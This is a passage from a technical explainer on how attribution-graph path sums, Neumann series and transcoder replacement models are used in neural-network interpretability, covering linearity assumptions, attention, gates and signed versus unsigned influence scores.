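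Katz (1953), in *A New Status Index Derived from Sociometric Analysis*, wanted to measure people's standing in a group by who chooses them as well as by how many do. Each member names others in answer to a question such as who really knows what is going on. Let K now be the matrix with a 1 in row i and column j if person i chooses person j (the source comes first here, unlike in W). Its powers count chains of choices. Katz assumed that every link works with the same probability a, so that a chain of k links has weight a^k, and summed over all chains:

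T = aK + a²K² + a³K³ + ... = (I − aK)^-1 − I.

A person's status is the sum of their column in T, apart from a final rescaling. In Katz's example of six people, two choose each other and are chosen by nobody else. Chains between these two can be arbitrarily long, but with a = 1/2 each person gets the finite score 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ... = 1. Under this index, someone with only two direct votes, which came from the two most popular members, ranked first, slightly ahead of the person with the most direct votes, four.

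The method works only if 1/a is greater than the largest eigenvalue of K. In the example, that eigenvalue is just under 1.7, so a must be below about 0.59. Katz also noted that solving a system of linear equations, six in this case, gives the whole infinite sum without computing any powers of the matrix.

Wassily Leontief's input-output economics calculates how much each industry must produce when industries consume one another's products. Let M[i, j] be the amount of product i needed to make one unit of product j, d the demand from final consumers, and p total production. Then p = Mp + d, the same equation as for the node values above, so p = (I − M)^-1 d. The cycles arise because industries depend on one another, as when steelmaking uses machines made of steel.

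Wyss-Gallifent works through an economy of three sectors in which consumers want 100, 200 and 300 units of the three products (d). Making these uses up 76, 110 and 165 units as inputs (Md). Making those inputs uses up about 44, 65 and 96 more (M²d), and each further round is smaller. Total production comes to about 281, 465 and 695 units, more than twice what consumers receive. National accounts still use this calculation. According to its *total requirements table* entry, the US Bureau of Economic Analysis publishes tables of the inputs needed, directly and indirectly, to deliver a dollar of output to final users.

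Economists also used the series to compute the inverse. Saibel and Berger (1957), in *Power Series Inversion of the Leontief Matrix*, credit F. V. Waugh with proposing it for large tables, because rounding errors accumulate in direct elimination. One adds terms until the result is accurate enough. In a graph without cycles, the series ends after finitely many terms.

When there are cycles, I − M can have an inverse even if the series diverges, and software that computes the inverse would give no warning. For example, 1/(1 − 2) is −1, but 1 + 2 + 4 + ... grows without limit. Wyss-Gallifent describes an economy in which one sector uses a whole unit of its own product to make each unit, and the other sectors need that product too. No level of production can meet any outside demand, but the formula still gives production levels of about −611, −796 and −3,685 units.

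This could matter when researchers simplify attribution graphs. Ameisen and colleagues group features with similar roles into supernodes. If one group contains features from layers 1 and 5 and another contains features from layer 3, edges can run both ways between the groups. The simplified graph then has a cycle that the original didn't, and its Neumann series no longer ends after a finite number of terms.

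### The norm condition in SCAN

Liu and colleagues state the inverse formula for a matrix whose norm is below 1. A norm measures a matrix's size. The maximum-row-sum norm, for example, is the largest sum of absolute values in any row. For norms like this one, the norm of a product is at most the product of the norms, so the norm of M^k is at most the kth power of the norm of M. If the norm of M is below 1, the powers of M go to zero and the series converges.

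The condition is therefore sufficient, but it can be much too strict. In Katz's example, the largest row sum is 3, which guarantees convergence only for a below 1/3, while the eigenvalue condition allows values up to about 0.59. The condition is unnecessary when there are no cycles. For example, the largest row sum in W is 4 and the column of e adds up to 7, but the series still ends after W³.

Ameisen and colleagues score nodes with a matrix A whose maximum-row-sum norm is exactly 1, so it fails the condition that this norm be below 1. They take the absolute values of the direct effects and divide them by each target's total, so every row of A sums to 1, except for the zero rows of nodes without inputs. If the graph had cycles, the series could diverge. For example, if every row of a matrix sums to 1, multiplying the matrix by a column of ones returns the same column, so 1 is an eigenvalue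 and the series diverges. The series for A converges because every path traced backward eventually reaches an embedding or error node, where it stops.

Liu and colleagues don't say which norm they mean, and the choice matters. Suppose we measure f1 and f2 in units 10 times as large as those of e and r, f3 in units 100 times as large, and y in units 1,000 times as large. The weight from e to f1 falls from 4 to 0.4, which is now the largest row sum in W. The computation is the same, but it now meets the condition. For any graph without cycles, some choice of units will meet the condition, so we can't use a norm above 1 to judge whether the series converges.

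The appendix to *SCAN* gives the better reason, that the matrix is nilpotent when the nodes are in layer order, so the practical algorithm is safe. A more serious problem is that Liu and colleagues define the matrix's entries as direct effects, each of which includes the source's activation. Products of these entries therefore contain extra activations, which is why the first path in the six-node example came to 48 instead of 6. Convergence guarantees that the sum is finite, but not that it is a total effect.

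### Partial sums as a measure of path length

Each power of A covers paths of one length, so stopping the series early gives the influence along short paths. Ameisen and colleagues sum the powers of A up to a chosen length, use the sum to find the influence of all embeddings on the logits, and divide this by the embeddings' total influence over paths of every length.

In the six-node example, y receives 3 from f2 and 2 from f3, so its row in A holds the shares 0.6 and 0.4. The other shares follow in the same way: f1 gets everything from e, f2 gets 0.75 from e, and f3 gets 0.6 from f1 and 0.4 from f2. The influence of e on y is then

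- 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45 over the path with two edges
- 0.4 × 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.36 over the two paths with three edges

The total is 0.81. Paths with two edges account for 56% of it and paths with three edges account for 44%, so the weighted average path length is 2.44 edges.

Ameisen and colleagues compared cross-layer transcoders with per-layer ones, which write only to the MLP output of their own layer, each with 10 million features in total. They averaged the influence at each path length over a set of ordinary text passages, and they consider shorter paths one of the most important advantages of the cross-layer design. In two example graphs of the same prompt, an analogy about capital cities, the average path length is 2.3 with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with the per-layer ones. A path from an embedding to a logit has one fewer feature than edges, so the average path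 has 1.3 features to interpret in the first graph and 2.7 in the second.

Much of the difference comes from amplification, in which similar features activate one another in successive layers. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph contains a path of length 7 made up entirely of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer graph replaces them all with features in layer 1. Ameisen and colleagues suggest that amplification may occur because the residual stream in many models grows exponentially in size from layer to layer. Normalization then scales everything down, so information that no layer amplifies becomes a smaller share of the total.

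Merging such a chain saves the reader from working out that seven nodes do the same job. It also makes tracing more reliable, because if a transcoder has failed to learn one feature in a long chain, the reader can't trace the path back past that point.

### What a merged chain can hide

The merged graph may also misstate the order of the model's steps. In the per-layer graph for the Copenhagen prompt, Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, which sets off a chain in which Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforce each other. Ameisen and colleagues point out that this exchange does not appear in the cross-layer graph. If the model works this way, the cross-layer graph is wrong about its mechanism.

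*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) demonstrates the problem in a small network whose mechanism is known because the researchers set its weights by hand. The network has four inputs, a, b, c and d, and computes whether a differs from b and c also differs from d. Its first layer makes the two comparisons and its second layer combines them. The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder on all 16 possible inputs. It reproduced both layers perfectly, but with enough pressure toward sparsity it used no features in the second layer. Instead, eight features in the first layer acted as a lookup table and wrote the final answer directly.

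In the transcoder's graph, every path from input to output passes through one feature and has two edges, so the third power of the graph's matrix is zero. The network itself needs two steps in sequence, and it can't produce the answer without the neuron in its second layer. Per-layer transcoders trained on the same network kept both steps. The Neumann series would sum the paths in either graph correctly, regardless of how well the graph matches the model.

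The paper attributes the shortcut to the training objective. The usual sparsity penalty depends on the length of the vector formed by concatenating a feature's output vectors for all layers. By the Pythagorean theorem, concatenating N vectors of equal length gives a vector only √N times as long as each one. Writing to four layers therefore incurs about twice the penalty of writing to one, whereas using four separate features would incur four times the penalty. Training thus favors early features that write to much later layers, whether or not the model computes its answer that early.

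Evidence from language models supports the same conclusion but is less direct. In GPT-2 Small, a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while per-layer transcoders trained in a matching setup had similar numbers in all layers. In Gemma-2-2B, nearly all the contribution to the top output came from the first two layers with the cross-layer transcoder, but it was spread across all layers with per-layer transcoders. The Gemma comparison used transcoders from two projects, so other differences in training may have contributed to this result.

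The researchers also studied how Gemma-2-2B recites the MIT software license, where the word "sell" follows a list of verbs. The per-layer graph contained features for lists of present-tense verbs. These features were active on 11 of 20 new prompts with such lists and on none of 20 controls. Suppressing them changed the prediction from "sell" to "selling", so they evidently affect the model's output. The researchers found no counterpart in the cross-layer graph, which made the recital look like pure memorization. They caution that nobody knows the model's true mechanism, and that the per-layer transcoders may have added intermediate steps that don't exist in the model.

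## The linearity assumptions and where they fail

Matrix algebra adds up the paths of a graph correctly whether or not the graph describes a real network. For the sum to describe the network, a node's total effect should equal the amount that the output loses when we set the node's activation to zero. The two matched for f2 in the six-node example, where its total effect on y is −1 and removing it raised y from 5 to 6. They match for any node if everything between it and the output is linear. A transformer isn't linear, so circuit tracing holds its nonlinear parts at the values they take on one prompt.

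### What has to stay constant

For a single edge, the source feature writes a vector into the residual stream, and the vector travels through attention heads and skip connections until the target reads it. With the attention weights frozen, each head is a linear map. Before the target reads the stream, a normalization layer divides it by a measure of its size. If we freeze that denominator too, the division only rescales the stream by a constant, which is also linear.

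No edge runs through an MLP, because the transcoder features that replace it are themselves nodes, and the transcoders' errors are constants.

The input of a target t is then a weighted sum plus a constant. Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026), in *DifFRACT*, trace circuits in the image generator FLUX.1 and state the identity that results:

h_t − b_t = Σ_s a_s × w(s→t),

where h_t is the target's input, b_t collects all the biases, and s runs over the active features, errors and embeddings that come before t.

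A path with more than one edge needs two further assumptions because it passes through at least one feature along the way. First, that feature's gate (whether it is on or off) must stay as it is on the prompt. Second, an active feature's output must equal its input, so that one extra unit in gives one extra unit out and the weights of successive edges multiply. ReLUs meet the second condition, as does the JumpReLU that Ameisen and colleagues use, which replaces inputs below a learned threshold with zero and leaves larger ones unchanged.

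*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) lists the ReLUs among the parts it freezes, along with attention patterns and normalization factors. Ameisen and colleagues leave the ReLUs unfrozen, as the only nonlinearities in their local replacement model. This choice doesn't affect a single edge, which ends at the target's input, before the ReLU. A sum over longer paths has to treat the ReLUs as frozen.

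The difference between edges and paths also affects how we should read experiments. Ameisen and colleagues point out that if attention stays frozen, an intervention is almost bound to confirm a direct edge, because the experiment uses the same fixed weights as the graph. If feature A excites B, B excites C, and C promotes a token, suppressing A will reduce B nearly by construction. Measuring whether C and the token's probability also fall is more informative.

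### Why the ordinary gradient is not enough

If we don't freeze normalization and attention, the contributions no longer add up to the output, even though backpropagation can differentiate through both. Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022) show this in *XAI for Transformers*. They multiply each input by the derivative of the output with respect to it, just as we multiplied activations by path sums, and check whether the total stays the same from layer to layer.

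Normalization reduces the total contribution to almost zero. LayerNorm, a common type, subtracts a vector's mean and divides by its standard deviation, so it turns both (3, −3) and (6, −6) into (1, −1). Since scaling the input leaves the output unchanged, the contributions (each input times its derivative) sum to zero, apart from the effect of a small constant in the denominator, which leaves almost nothing to divide among earlier nodes. Freezing the denominator at 3 for the input (3, −3) makes the contributions to the first output sum to its actual value, 1.

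An attention score can be counted twice when each factor's contribution is measured as its value times its derivative. The score is the product of a quantity from the position that attends (the query) and a quantity from the position it attends to (the key). If these are 2 and 3, the score is 6. The derivative with respect to each factor is the other factor, so each factor contributes 6, and the total is 12. In the formula that Ali and colleagues derive for an attention layer, this double counting appears as an unwanted term equal to twice a covariance between the scores and the vectors that the head carries. Freezing the attention pattern removes this term.

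Implementing either change only requires stopping the gradient at the chosen place. In most of their tests on text, images and molecules, the resulting explanations were better than those from the ordinary gradient or attention rollout.

A frozen layer gives contributions that add up, but it can mispredict what happens when its input changes. If we halve the vector (3, −3), the frozen layer returns (0.5, −0.5), while the real layer still returns (1, −1).

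### What biases do to the accounting

A bias is a constant that a unit adds to its input, so it doesn't come from any node in the graph. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019) prove in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* that if a ReLU network has no biases, its output equals the sum, over all inputs, of each input times the derivative of the output with respect to it. If the network has biases, we also have to add each bias times the derivative of the output with respect to that bias.

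Suppose f3 had a bias of 1. Its input would be 6 − 4 + 1 = 3, and y would be 6. The weights are the same as before, so e and r still contribute 5.25 and −0.25. The bias contributes the remaining 1.

A bias can even account for the whole output. Srinivas and Fleuret discuss the function 1 − ReLU(1 − x). At x = 2 the ReLU outputs 0, so the function outputs 1 and small changes in x don't affect it. The constant 1 therefore gets all the credit for the output, even though the function depends on x elsewhere.

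Mazur and colleagues' constant b_t includes the target's own bias, the output biases of earlier transcoders, the biases of the attention layers and the shifts that normalization adds. They leave b_t out of the graph, so the edges account for h_t − b_t rather than h_t. They also keep the transcoders' output biases out of the error nodes, so that an error node measures only what the transcoder failed to capture.

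### Signed shares of a target's input

Total effects are in the units of the output. To express them as fractions of it, divide each direct effect by the input of its target:

N[t, s] = a_s × w(s→t) / h_t.

For an output node, h_t is the logit. The entries of N are signed shares. If there are no biases, the shares for each target that has inputs sum to 1.

Now follow a path from s through m to t. Its strength in N is

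N[t, m] × N[m, s] = (a_m × w(m→t) / h_t) × (a_s × w(s→m) / h_m).

Since m is on, its output a_m equals its input h_m, and the two cancel. What remains is

a_s × w(s→m) × w(m→t) / h_t.

Every intermediate node on a longer path cancels in the same way. The strength of any path in N is therefore the source's activation times the path's strength in W, divided by the target's input. Adding up all the paths from s to y gives

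((I − N)^-1 − I)[y, s] = a_s × (total derivative of y with respect to s) / y.

The numerator is the total effect of s. The division also removes the extra activations that made the product of direct effects 48 for the path e → f1 → f3 → y. In N, this path has strength 1 × 3 × 0.4 = 1.2, and multiplying that by the logit of 5 gives the correct effect, 6.

In the example, the shares of y, f1 and f2 are the same as in A, the matrix of absolute shares. Only those of f3 differ. Its input of 2 is made up of 6 from f1 and −4 from f2, so its signed shares are 3 and −2. The path sums are:

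| Node | Calculation | Share of y | Total effect (share × 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| f3 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 2 |
| f1 | 0.4 × 3 | 1.2 | 6 |
| f2 | 0.6 + 0.4 × (−2) | −0.2 | −1 |
| e | 1.2 × 1 + (−0.2) × 0.75 | 1.05 | 5.25 |
| r | (−0.2) × 0.25 | −0.05 | −0.25 |

The shares of e and r sum to 1 because all influence in the graph starts at one of them. All five shares sum to more than 1 because influence that flows from e through f1 is counted in both nodes' shares.

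The denominator has to be the feature's full input, including its bias, so that it cancels the feature's output. For example, if f3 has a bias of 1, its input is 3 and the edge from f1 has a share of 6/3 = 2. Leaving the bias out of the denominator would make the share 6/2 = 3, which would raise f1's total effect from the correct 6 to 9.

Shares can also be very large when positive and negative inputs nearly cancel. If the weight from f1 to f3 were 1.01, f3's input would be 0.04 and its shares 101 and −100. These large shares don't distort a path sum, because f3's own share of y would be correspondingly small. But if y is close to zero, every share of y becomes very large. Ameisen and colleagues take absolute values before dividing, which keeps shares between 0 and 1, but the identity above no longer holds.

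The identity predates transcoders. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) compares the path sum that backpropagation computes with relevance propagation, which divides each unit's score among its inputs in proportion to their contributions. At each nonlinearity f with input z, relevance propagation multiplies a path by f(z)/z instead of the slope f′(z). For a ReLU, the two factors are equal, so the methods agree. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) had already shown this agreement for piecewise linear networks, provided that the division of scores takes biases into account.

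For other functions they can differ greatly. For example, a sigmoid outputs 0.5 when its input is zero, so f(z)/z grows without limit as z approaches zero. Ancona and colleagues found that relevance propagation gave no meaningful results for networks with sigmoids. Signed shares therefore require features whose output equals their input.

### When a gate switches

Removing f2 gave the predicted result because every other feature stayed on, but removing f1 turns f3 off. The total effect of f1 on y is 6, so the path sum predicts that y will fall from 5 to −1. Without f1, however, the input to f3 is −4, and the ReLU sends zero to y instead of −4. This leaves y with the 3 that it gets directly from f2, so the path sum overstates the fall by a factor of three.

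We can see where the path sum goes wrong by lowering f1 gradually. As predicted, y falls by 1.5 for each unit that f1 falls, until f1 reaches about 2.67. At that point f3 switches off, and y stays at 3 as f1 falls further. Ancona and colleagues show that the true effect of removing an input equals its value times the average derivative between zero and that value. Here the derivative is 1.5 for a third of the way and zero for the rest, so the average is 0.5 and y actually falls by 4 × 0.5 = 2. The path sum uses the derivative at the starting point for the whole distance.

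The failure depends on which nodes we remove together. Removing f1 and f2 together brings y to 0, as their total effects of 6 and −1 predict. Without f2's inhibition, f3's input falls to zero but not below it.

Removing a feature can also open a gate. Suppose the model has another feature that gets 5 from e and −8 from f1. Its input is −3, so it is off and doesn't appear in the graph. If we remove f1, the other feature's input becomes 5 and it starts to affect whatever it feeds. A path sum over only the active features can't predict this effect.

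Ameisen and colleagues found a circuit like this in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Its "can't answer" features are normally on, and features for familiar people or questions suppress them. To explain why the model makes up an answer, we need to know what turned the "can't answer" features off, but a graph of active features leaves out features that are off. The researchers found the "can't answer" features by pairing prompts about a known person, such as Michael Jordan, with prompts about an invented one, such as Michael Batkin, and looking at features that were active in at least one prompt of each pair. Once we know which inactive feature to examine, the method still works, because we can split a feature's input into contributions even if the input is negative, as Mazur and colleagues note.

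### When attention does the work

A path sum with frozen attention credits the information a head carries but not the features that determine where the head attends. Suppose a head attends to two tokens. The first would add 4 to a logit if it got all the attention, and the second would add nothing. A feature elsewhere in the prompt raises the first token's score from 0 to 2, while the second token's score is 0. The softmax, which turns scores into attention weights, then gives the first token a weight of 0.88, so the head adds 3.52 to the logit. Without the feature, the weights would be equal and the head would add 2. Removing the feature therefore lowers the logit by 1.52, but the path sum gives the feature a total effect of zero.

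Ameisen and colleagues describe prompts where this hides the main part of the computation. In one example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The attribution graph has strong edges from features on the earlier "Sally" token to the "Sally" logit and to features that promote saying "Sally". It shows that the model copied the name, but not why it copied from that token rather than another. Presumably the model chose that token because "Sally" followed "Aunt" earlier in the prompt, and that information acts through the attention pattern.

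They also asked the model in what year World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The model answered B. The graph traces this answer to the letter "B" and to a feature for tokens that follow "(b)", but it omits the important step of recognizing 1945 as correct. Interventions showed that three features that mark correct answers played a crucial part, but they influence the output through attention.

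The same problem may explain low scores that seem unproblematic. When the model has to complete the acronym for "The National Digital Analytics Group", the word "National" has little influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect the word mainly affects where attention heads attend. A small total effect is therefore weak evidence that a node doesn't matter.

### Crediting pairs of features

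Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the method to explain attention scores. Before the softmax, a head's score is

score = x_q^T × W_QK × x_k,

where x_q and x_k are the residual stream at the query and key positions and W_QK is a fixed matrix. The score is bilinear, which means it is linear in either vector while the other stays fixed. Each vector is a sum of features, a bias and a reconstruction error. Multiplying out the two sums gives one term for every pair of a query-side part and a key-side part, and these terms add up exactly to the score. Kamath and colleagues call the terms QK attributions.

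On the Aunt Sally prompt, the heads that copy the name attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. Before this step, other heads move the information that the previous word was "Aunt" onto the "Sally" token. They do so because features for first names on the query side match features for titles such as "Aunt" or "Mr." on the key side. When the researchers suppressed the aunt-and-uncle features only in the keys of the relevant heads, the model stopped copying the name and predicted typical names for an aunt.

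This effect required interventions on roughly 3 to 10% of all heads. The researchers suspect that when one head stops attending, later heads compensate. Freezing the attention of the other heads reduced the number of interventions needed by more than half. An experiment with frozen attention can therefore overstate how much the model depends on a particular head.

For the multiple-choice question, the important heads matched "correct answer" features on the key side with both multiple-choice context features and the bias on the query side. The heads therefore tend to attend to correct answers by default, and more strongly in multiple-choice contexts. Leaving out the biases would lose part of this explanation. To test the mechanism, Kamath and colleagues lowered the "correct answer" features on option B and raised them on A or C. They couldn't trace how the model had identified 1945 as correct,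 because error nodes hid the inputs from other tokens.

In another case, almost the whole answer depends on the attention pattern. The model answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. In both graphs, the deciding features receive strong input from fairly similar features on the word "banana", so these inputs don't explain why the answers differ. The difference is in which heads carry the information. One group of heads attends to "banana" when the color fits, and another when it doesn't. Strengthening "red" and weakening "yellow" on the query side of these heads was enough to change the answer from "Yes" to "No".

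QK attributions don't fit into a path sum. The effect of a query-side feature on the attention score depends on which key-side features are active, so it has no fixed weight to enter in W. We could fix the query and treat the score as linear in the key, or the other way round. Doing both and adding the results would count the score twice, just as counting the full product 2 × 3 once for each factor gives 12 instead of 6. If one earlier node feeds both sides, the score contains the square of its activation, which no product of fixed weights along a path can produce. The number of terms also grows, since 100 features on each side give 10,000 pairs for one head and one pair of positions.

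Another difficulty is that the softmax makes positions compete, so a token may get attention because its own score is high or because the other tokens' scores are low. Kamath and colleagues can inspect the scores at every position, but they have no automatic way to find the important negative terms. They use the pairs to explain individual edges of the graph and don't add them to the influence along paths.

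To know which heads to explain, they also had to determine which ones carry each edge. A transcoder edge can sum over trillions of routes through successive heads, so they switched to sparse autoencoders, which reconstruct a layer's activations from sparse features instead of predicting an MLP's output. With such features at every layer, an edge no longer runs through chains of heads, though several heads in the same layer may still carry parts of it. This let them explain attention, but an edge may now also pass through an MLP, which isn't linear, so the linearity assumption that held with transcoders may fail.

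Another option is to change the model. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) compares ordinary GPT-2 with a version trained to attend sparsely. The sparse version needed on average 16.1 times fewer query-key pairs and 3.4 times fewer heads to cover 90% of the attribution behind each edge. On the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", it needed five heads, while the ordinary model needed more than forty. This makes attention easier to explain, but the explanation applies to the retrained model rather than the original.

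Chen, van Stein and Plaat (2026), in *Every Component is a Lookup*, send credit backward through keys and queries as well as values. With the query fixed, an attention score splits into one term for each earlier component that wrote to the key position, and their method divides the credit in proportion to these terms. It needs one run of the original model and no transcoders. They tested it on sentences like "Alice and Bob went to the store. Bob gave a drink to", which should continue with "Alice". On 100 such prompts, the method traced GPT-2 Small's answer mainly to the right name in 97% of cases. They also found that the second "Bob" lost its credit while the first kept it, which matches an earlier finding that repeating a name makes the model avoid it. The pattern disappeared in control sentences with three different names.

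These results suggest that the method finds the right paths, but the strengths it assigns them are not total effects in the sense used here. Some versions give keys, queries and values a third of the credit each, and a fixed lower limit on denominators keeps shares from becoming extremely large. Both are choices about how to divide credit and aren't derived from how the output would change.

### How well the replacement model predicts changes

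Even apart from attention and gates, the local replacement model may respond differently from the original model. Ameisen and colleagues tested this on their 18-layer model by perturbing the residual stream at one token position in both models and comparing the resulting changes at each later layer. Some perturbations were in random directions, some were in directions that a feature reads, and some came from changing an earlier feature.

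One layer after the intervention, the changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. The normalized squared error was about 0.4. If this is the squared difference divided by the squared size of the true change, predicting no change would give an error of 1. Two vectors of equal length with a cosine similarity of 0.8 have an error of 2 − 2 × 0.8 = 0.4, so the figures are consistent with the predicted change being about the right size but in a somewhat wrong direction.

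Both measures got worse with depth. The direction deteriorated gradually, but the size could become badly wrong, and more so with larger transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen normalization denominators are the cause. In the original model, a larger residual stream leads to a larger denominator, which limits the change. In the local replacement model, the denominator stays fixed, so it doesn't limit the change in this way.

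Per-layer transcoders did about as well on direction. Their error was lower one layer after the intervention, but the error of the largest ones grew slightly faster over several layers.

These tests are easier than using a path sum to predict how the unmodified model responds. The researchers froze attention in the original model too, so the comparison leaves out any change in where heads attend. They also let the gates in the replacement model switch, so features that were off could turn on. The discrepancies they found therefore come mainly from the transcoders and the normalization. A path sum also has to assume fixed gates and fixed attention, so it should do worse on large interventions. It can still be useful for ranking features, since summed influence correlates fairly well with the effects of removing them.

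Interventions often need to be stronger than the graph suggests. Ameisen and colleagues report that setting a feature to zero was frequently not enough to change the model's answer, and that they had to set it to a negative multiple of its original value. They attribute this partly to their experiments capturing only part of each mechanism.

An experiment on a personal blog, *One Nonlinearity Left*, illustrates how much the gates alone can matter. The author built a toy network with eight layers of 96 features and no attention, reversed the sign of one feature in an early layer and compared the actual changes in later features with the graph's prediction:

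| Layers later | Cosine similarity | Squared error | Squared error with normalization frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.997 | 0.006 | 0.000 |
| 2 | 0.796 | 0.370 | 0.350 |
| 4 | 0.647 | 0.644 | 0.601 |
| 6 | 0.483 | 0.772 | 0.736 |

With normalization frozen, the prediction is exact one layer downstream, where no path has passed through a gate yet. Two layers downstream, about 95% of the error remains even with normalization frozen. The author attributes this remaining error to the features that had crossed their thresholds, about 20 of the 96 in each layer.

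The blog presents this as an explanation of the result from the 18-layer model, but it can't be, because the gates in that test were free to switch. The toy compares a network with fixed gates to the same network with free gates. It has no original model that a transcoder could misrepresent, and the number of gates that switch depends on how the author built it. The toy shows that gate errors can build up quickly along paths, but not how large they are in a language model.

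### Exact sums in an unfaithful model

On its own prompt, the local replacement model reproduces the original model's output by construction. Mazur and colleagues checked this for 512 prompts and four steps of image generation. The average cosine similarity between the two models' results was between 0.985 and 1.000, and they attributed the difference to rounding. This is a good test of the code but not of the explanation, because even a transcoder with random weights would pass. The error nodes would correct whatever it got wrong.

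A better test removes this help. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) distinguishes reconstruction (how closely a transcoder matches an MLP's output) from replacement (how closely the whole model behaves like the original with the transcoders in place). The paper argues that transcoders should be judged by replacement, and that changes to the replacement model should have the same effects as changes to the original. A replacement model can match the original's behavior but respond differently to changes. For example, the cross-layer transcoder in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* gave all the right outputs while skipping a step in the original model's computation.

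This matters for path sums in particular because they are built from derivatives, and two networks can have the same output but different derivatives. Olah (2025) constructs such a case in an informal note, *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*. The original network takes the absolute value of each input separately. A transcoder was trained on this network's behavior using mostly random inputs, but with one input repeated often, a vector p with 1 in its first three places and 0 elsewhere. The transcoder learned a feature, absent from the original network, that recognizes p as a whole and outputs the answer for it.

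Suppose this feature adds the first three inputs, subtracts 2 and passes the result through a ReLU to each of the first three outputs. For p, it computes 3 − 2 = 1, which is correct. In the original network, the first output depends only on the first input, so a path sum gives that input all the credit. In the transcoder, each of the three inputs contributes 1 to the first output, and the bias contributes −2. Both path sums equal the correct output, with no errors to add back and no change in any gate or attention pattern, but the transcoder's sum credits the second and third inputs, which don't affect the first output in the original network.

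Olah found that such features appear when the training data repeat an input and the training also rewards sparsity, since one memorized feature can replace three. Repeating p in only 5% of the data was enough. To fix this, Olah suggests training the transcoder to match the MLP's derivatives as well as its outputs. Computing all the derivatives would take too much computation, but comparing them along random directions gives the same result on average and needs only backpropagation. In the toy model this removed the memorized feature, though the features for the three inputs were slightly distorted.

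Matching derivatives may be harder in a language model. A transcoder could learn features with large weights and strongly negative biases, which change its derivatives but are rarely active. Olah also doubts that a perfect match is desirable. If a model spreads each concept over several neurons that it also uses for other concepts, some of its derivatives reflect this sharing rather than the computation we want to explain.

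## Signed and unsigned path sums

The signed shares in N give each node's exact total effect as long as the gates stay fixed, but they are awkward for ranking nodes because they can be negative or far above 1. Circuit tracing therefore usually ranks nodes with the matrix A, whose entries are never negative. A path sum from A always lies between 0 and 1, but it does not measure how much the output depends on the node.

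### A walk backward from the output

To build A, Ameisen and colleagues divide the absolute value of each direct effect by the total for its target:

A[t, s] = |a_s × w(s→t)| / Σ_k |a_k × w(k→t)|.

In the six-node example, A differs from N only in the row of f3, where the shares of f1 and f2 are 0.6 and 0.4 instead of 3 and −2.

Each target's shares are nonnegative and sum to 1, so we can treat them as probabilities in a random walk. The walk starts at the logit y and steps backward along the edges, moving from each node to one of its inputs with the probabilities in that node's row. From y it moves to f2 with probability 0.6 and to f3 with probability 0.4. It ends at e or r because no edges enter them.

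The entry of A^k for target y and source v is the probability that the walker is at v after k steps. Adding up the powers gives the expected number of visits to v. Because the graph has no cycles, the walker can visit a node at most once, so the expected number of visits is also the probability of a visit. The indirect influence of v on y, which is an entry of (I − A)^-1 − I, is therefore the probability that the walk passes through v. In the example, these probabilities are:

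- f3: 0.4
- f2: 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.76
- f1: 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24
- e: 0.24 × 1 + 0.76 × 0.75 = 0.81
- r: 0.76 × 0.25 = 0.19

The scores of e and r sum to 1 because every walk ends at one of them. The three features' scores sum to 1.4, which is the average number of features a walk passes through.

When a graph has several logits, Ameisen and colleagues weight each by its token's probability, as if the walker first drew an output token at random. The matrix's rows represent targets, so the weights must multiply it from the left. The published pseudocode multiplies from the right, which would give every node a score of zero because no edge leaves a logit.

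### What the absolute values change

If a target has no bias and all its inputs are positive, its row in A equals its row in N. If this is true of every node, a node's total effect is its walk probability times the logit.

Inhibition breaks this equality because taking absolute values removes the minus signs and makes the denominators larger. Let P be the sum of a target's positive inputs and M the combined size of its negative ones. Leaving biases aside, A divides by P + M and N divides by P − M, so shares in N are (P + M)/(P − M) times as large as in A. For f3 this factor is (6 + 4)/(6 − 4) = 5, so the path f1 → f3 → y has a strength of 0.24 in A and 1.2 in N.

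Restoring the minus signs alone would not fix the scores. If we gave the edge from f2 to f3 the value −0.4, f2 would score 0.6 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.44, which is positive even though removing f2 raises y. Also including the factor of 5 makes the second term −0.8 and the sum −0.2, which is the correct share.

The table compares both scores with what happens to y when we remove a node and let the gates switch:

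| Node | Unsigned score | Signed share | Effect of removal on y |
|---|---|---|---|
| e | 0.81 | 1.05 | falls by 4.25 |
| f2 | 0.76 | −0.2 | rises by 1 |
| f3 | 0.40 | 0.4 | falls by 2 |
| f1 | 0.24 | 1.2 | falls by 2 |
| r | 0.19 | −0.05 | rises by 0.25 |

The unsigned score ranks f2 first among the features and f1 last. But removing f2 changes y the least of the three, and removing f1 changes it as much as removing f3. The signed share gets the direction of every effect right and ranks f2 last by size, though it overstates the importance of f1.

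The walker can reach f1 only through f3, so f1's unsigned score can't be higher than f3's, although its signed share can be. The unsigned limit has some basis in the network. Since f3 can't fall below zero, weakening its inputs can lower y by at most 2, however strongly f1 drives f3.

### Arguments for and against signs

*Through the Looking Glass* (2026) argues for keeping the signs of contributions instead of taking their absolute values or positive parts. Abnar and Zuidema introduced attention flow partly because several paths can share an edge, but maximum flow requires nonnegative capacities. The paper points out that shared edges aren't a problem for signed contributions in a locally linear model, since contributions along different paths add. According to the paper, the difficulty is in the experiments, because removing one component changes what the remaining ones compute.

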